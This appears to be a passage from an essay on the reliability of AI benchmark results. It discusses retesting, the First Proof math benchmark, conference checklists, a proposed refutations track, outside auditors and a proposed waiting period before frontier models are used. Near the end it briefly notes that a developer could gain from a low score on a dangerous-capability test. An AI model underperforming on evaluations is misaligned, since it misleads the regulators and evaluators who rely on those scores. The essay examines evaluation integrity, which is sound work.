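An outsider can check a benchmark score by running the test again. This is easiest with an open-weight model, since anyone who keeps a copy can test the same model years later. If a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders can still test it, but the company may change or withdraw it. Outsiders can't retest an unreleased model. Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof told Scientific American that the organizers would need to run such a model themselves, because otherwise "it's not clear what we're testing".

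Retesting can catch inflated results within days, as it did with Llama 4 and o3. It also catches weak baselines when the models are small, although this took months for the reasoning models that Hochlehnert and colleagues retested. But retesting can't detect contamination or show how many private variants a company tried.

The third batch of First Proof exposed another weakness. In mathematics, at least, the models that are easiest to check appear to be well behind those that companies make the boldest claims about. The batch's only open-weight entrant, built on Moonshot's Kimi K3, solved none of the ten problems, and referees found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, ten months earlier. Kimi K3 might have done better with different software around it.

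A full public record helps catch false or inflated results even when the model is closed. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) links to every solution, referee report and log, and to the source code of the software around the models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes another team's attempt at the same problems with its own system. That team's grades are less reliable than the referees', because a language model compared the final statements with the published answers and nobody reviewed the proofs.

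### Checklists and refutations

Conferences can make retesting easier by asking authors for more information. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions such as how many runs the authors made and how they chose their settings. It also encouraged authors to share their code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019.

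Some of that increase might have happened without the new policy, and more disclosure doesn't show that the results were right. Disclosure still matters, as the errors in the civil war studies showed. But a checklist works only if authors and referees take it seriously. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmark papers from NeurIPS and five other conferences, and most still compared models without statistical tests.

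Shared code helps catch false results only if someone uses it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers would get credit for showing that an earlier paper was wrong. They include one sample submission but have not measured the track's effect.

The race model suggests that such a track would have to be large. In the model, a team in a crowded field benefits from checking its own results only if others expose more than a quarter of errors, so a track that raised exposure from 1% to 10% would have no effect. Raising it from 30% to 50% would increase the optimal quality for a team from 0.17 to 0.50. Real researchers also care about their reputations and about being right, so the exact threshold shouldn't be taken literally. Still, the model suggests that organizers should focus refutations on the most influential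 papers, where they could realistically check a large share.

### Outside auditors

Scoop protection and Chatbot Arena's new labels change incentives a little, but neither lets outsiders see a company's private tests, which auditors might be able to do. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards exist.

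An auditor with good access could find faults that retesting misses. The auditor could count the variants a company tried, check that the tested model was the released one, and look for unfavorable results that the company left out of a system card. But an audit of internal controls might confirm little more than that the company followed its own procedures, which it could do while still using a benchmark with a bad answer key.

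Nobody knows yet whether these audits will work. First Proof's organizers chose the questions, ran the tests, hid the systems' identities from the referees and published the reports. Readers should expect less from an audit if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see, and approves the final text. OpenAI, for example, has the right to approve METR's evaluation reports.

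### A waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic could gain, since a rich company can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor, and a wait might protect whoever is ahead. But the rules would bind Anthropic too, and a wait does the most harm to a company whose newest model does much of its research. Even if Sacks is right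 about the motive, outside testing could make system cards more reliable.

The waiting period would do less for rigor directly. It limits how a company uses a model in its own research, so by itself it wouldn't stop the company from launching the model or advertising an inflated score on the first day. It would mainly slow development of the next model.

A required delay before publication could still help indirectly, by letting researchers test carefully without falling behind. In the simplest race model, a researcher in a crowded field stops checking at t = 0.69, when quality is 0.50. If a rule prevented both rivals from publishing before t = 2, she could keep checking until then, and quality would reach 0.86. This works only if she spends the extra time on checking. Testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 after two months, which suggests that a delay of 60 to 90 days could be long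 enough to matter. More time wouldn't help a team that doesn't know its training and test data overlap.

The rule would also need a way to decide which models are "much stronger". A company that wanted to avoid the wait would benefit from a low score, as it does in a test for dangerous abilities. Regulators would need outside evaluators with enough time, computing power and access to find out what the model can really do.
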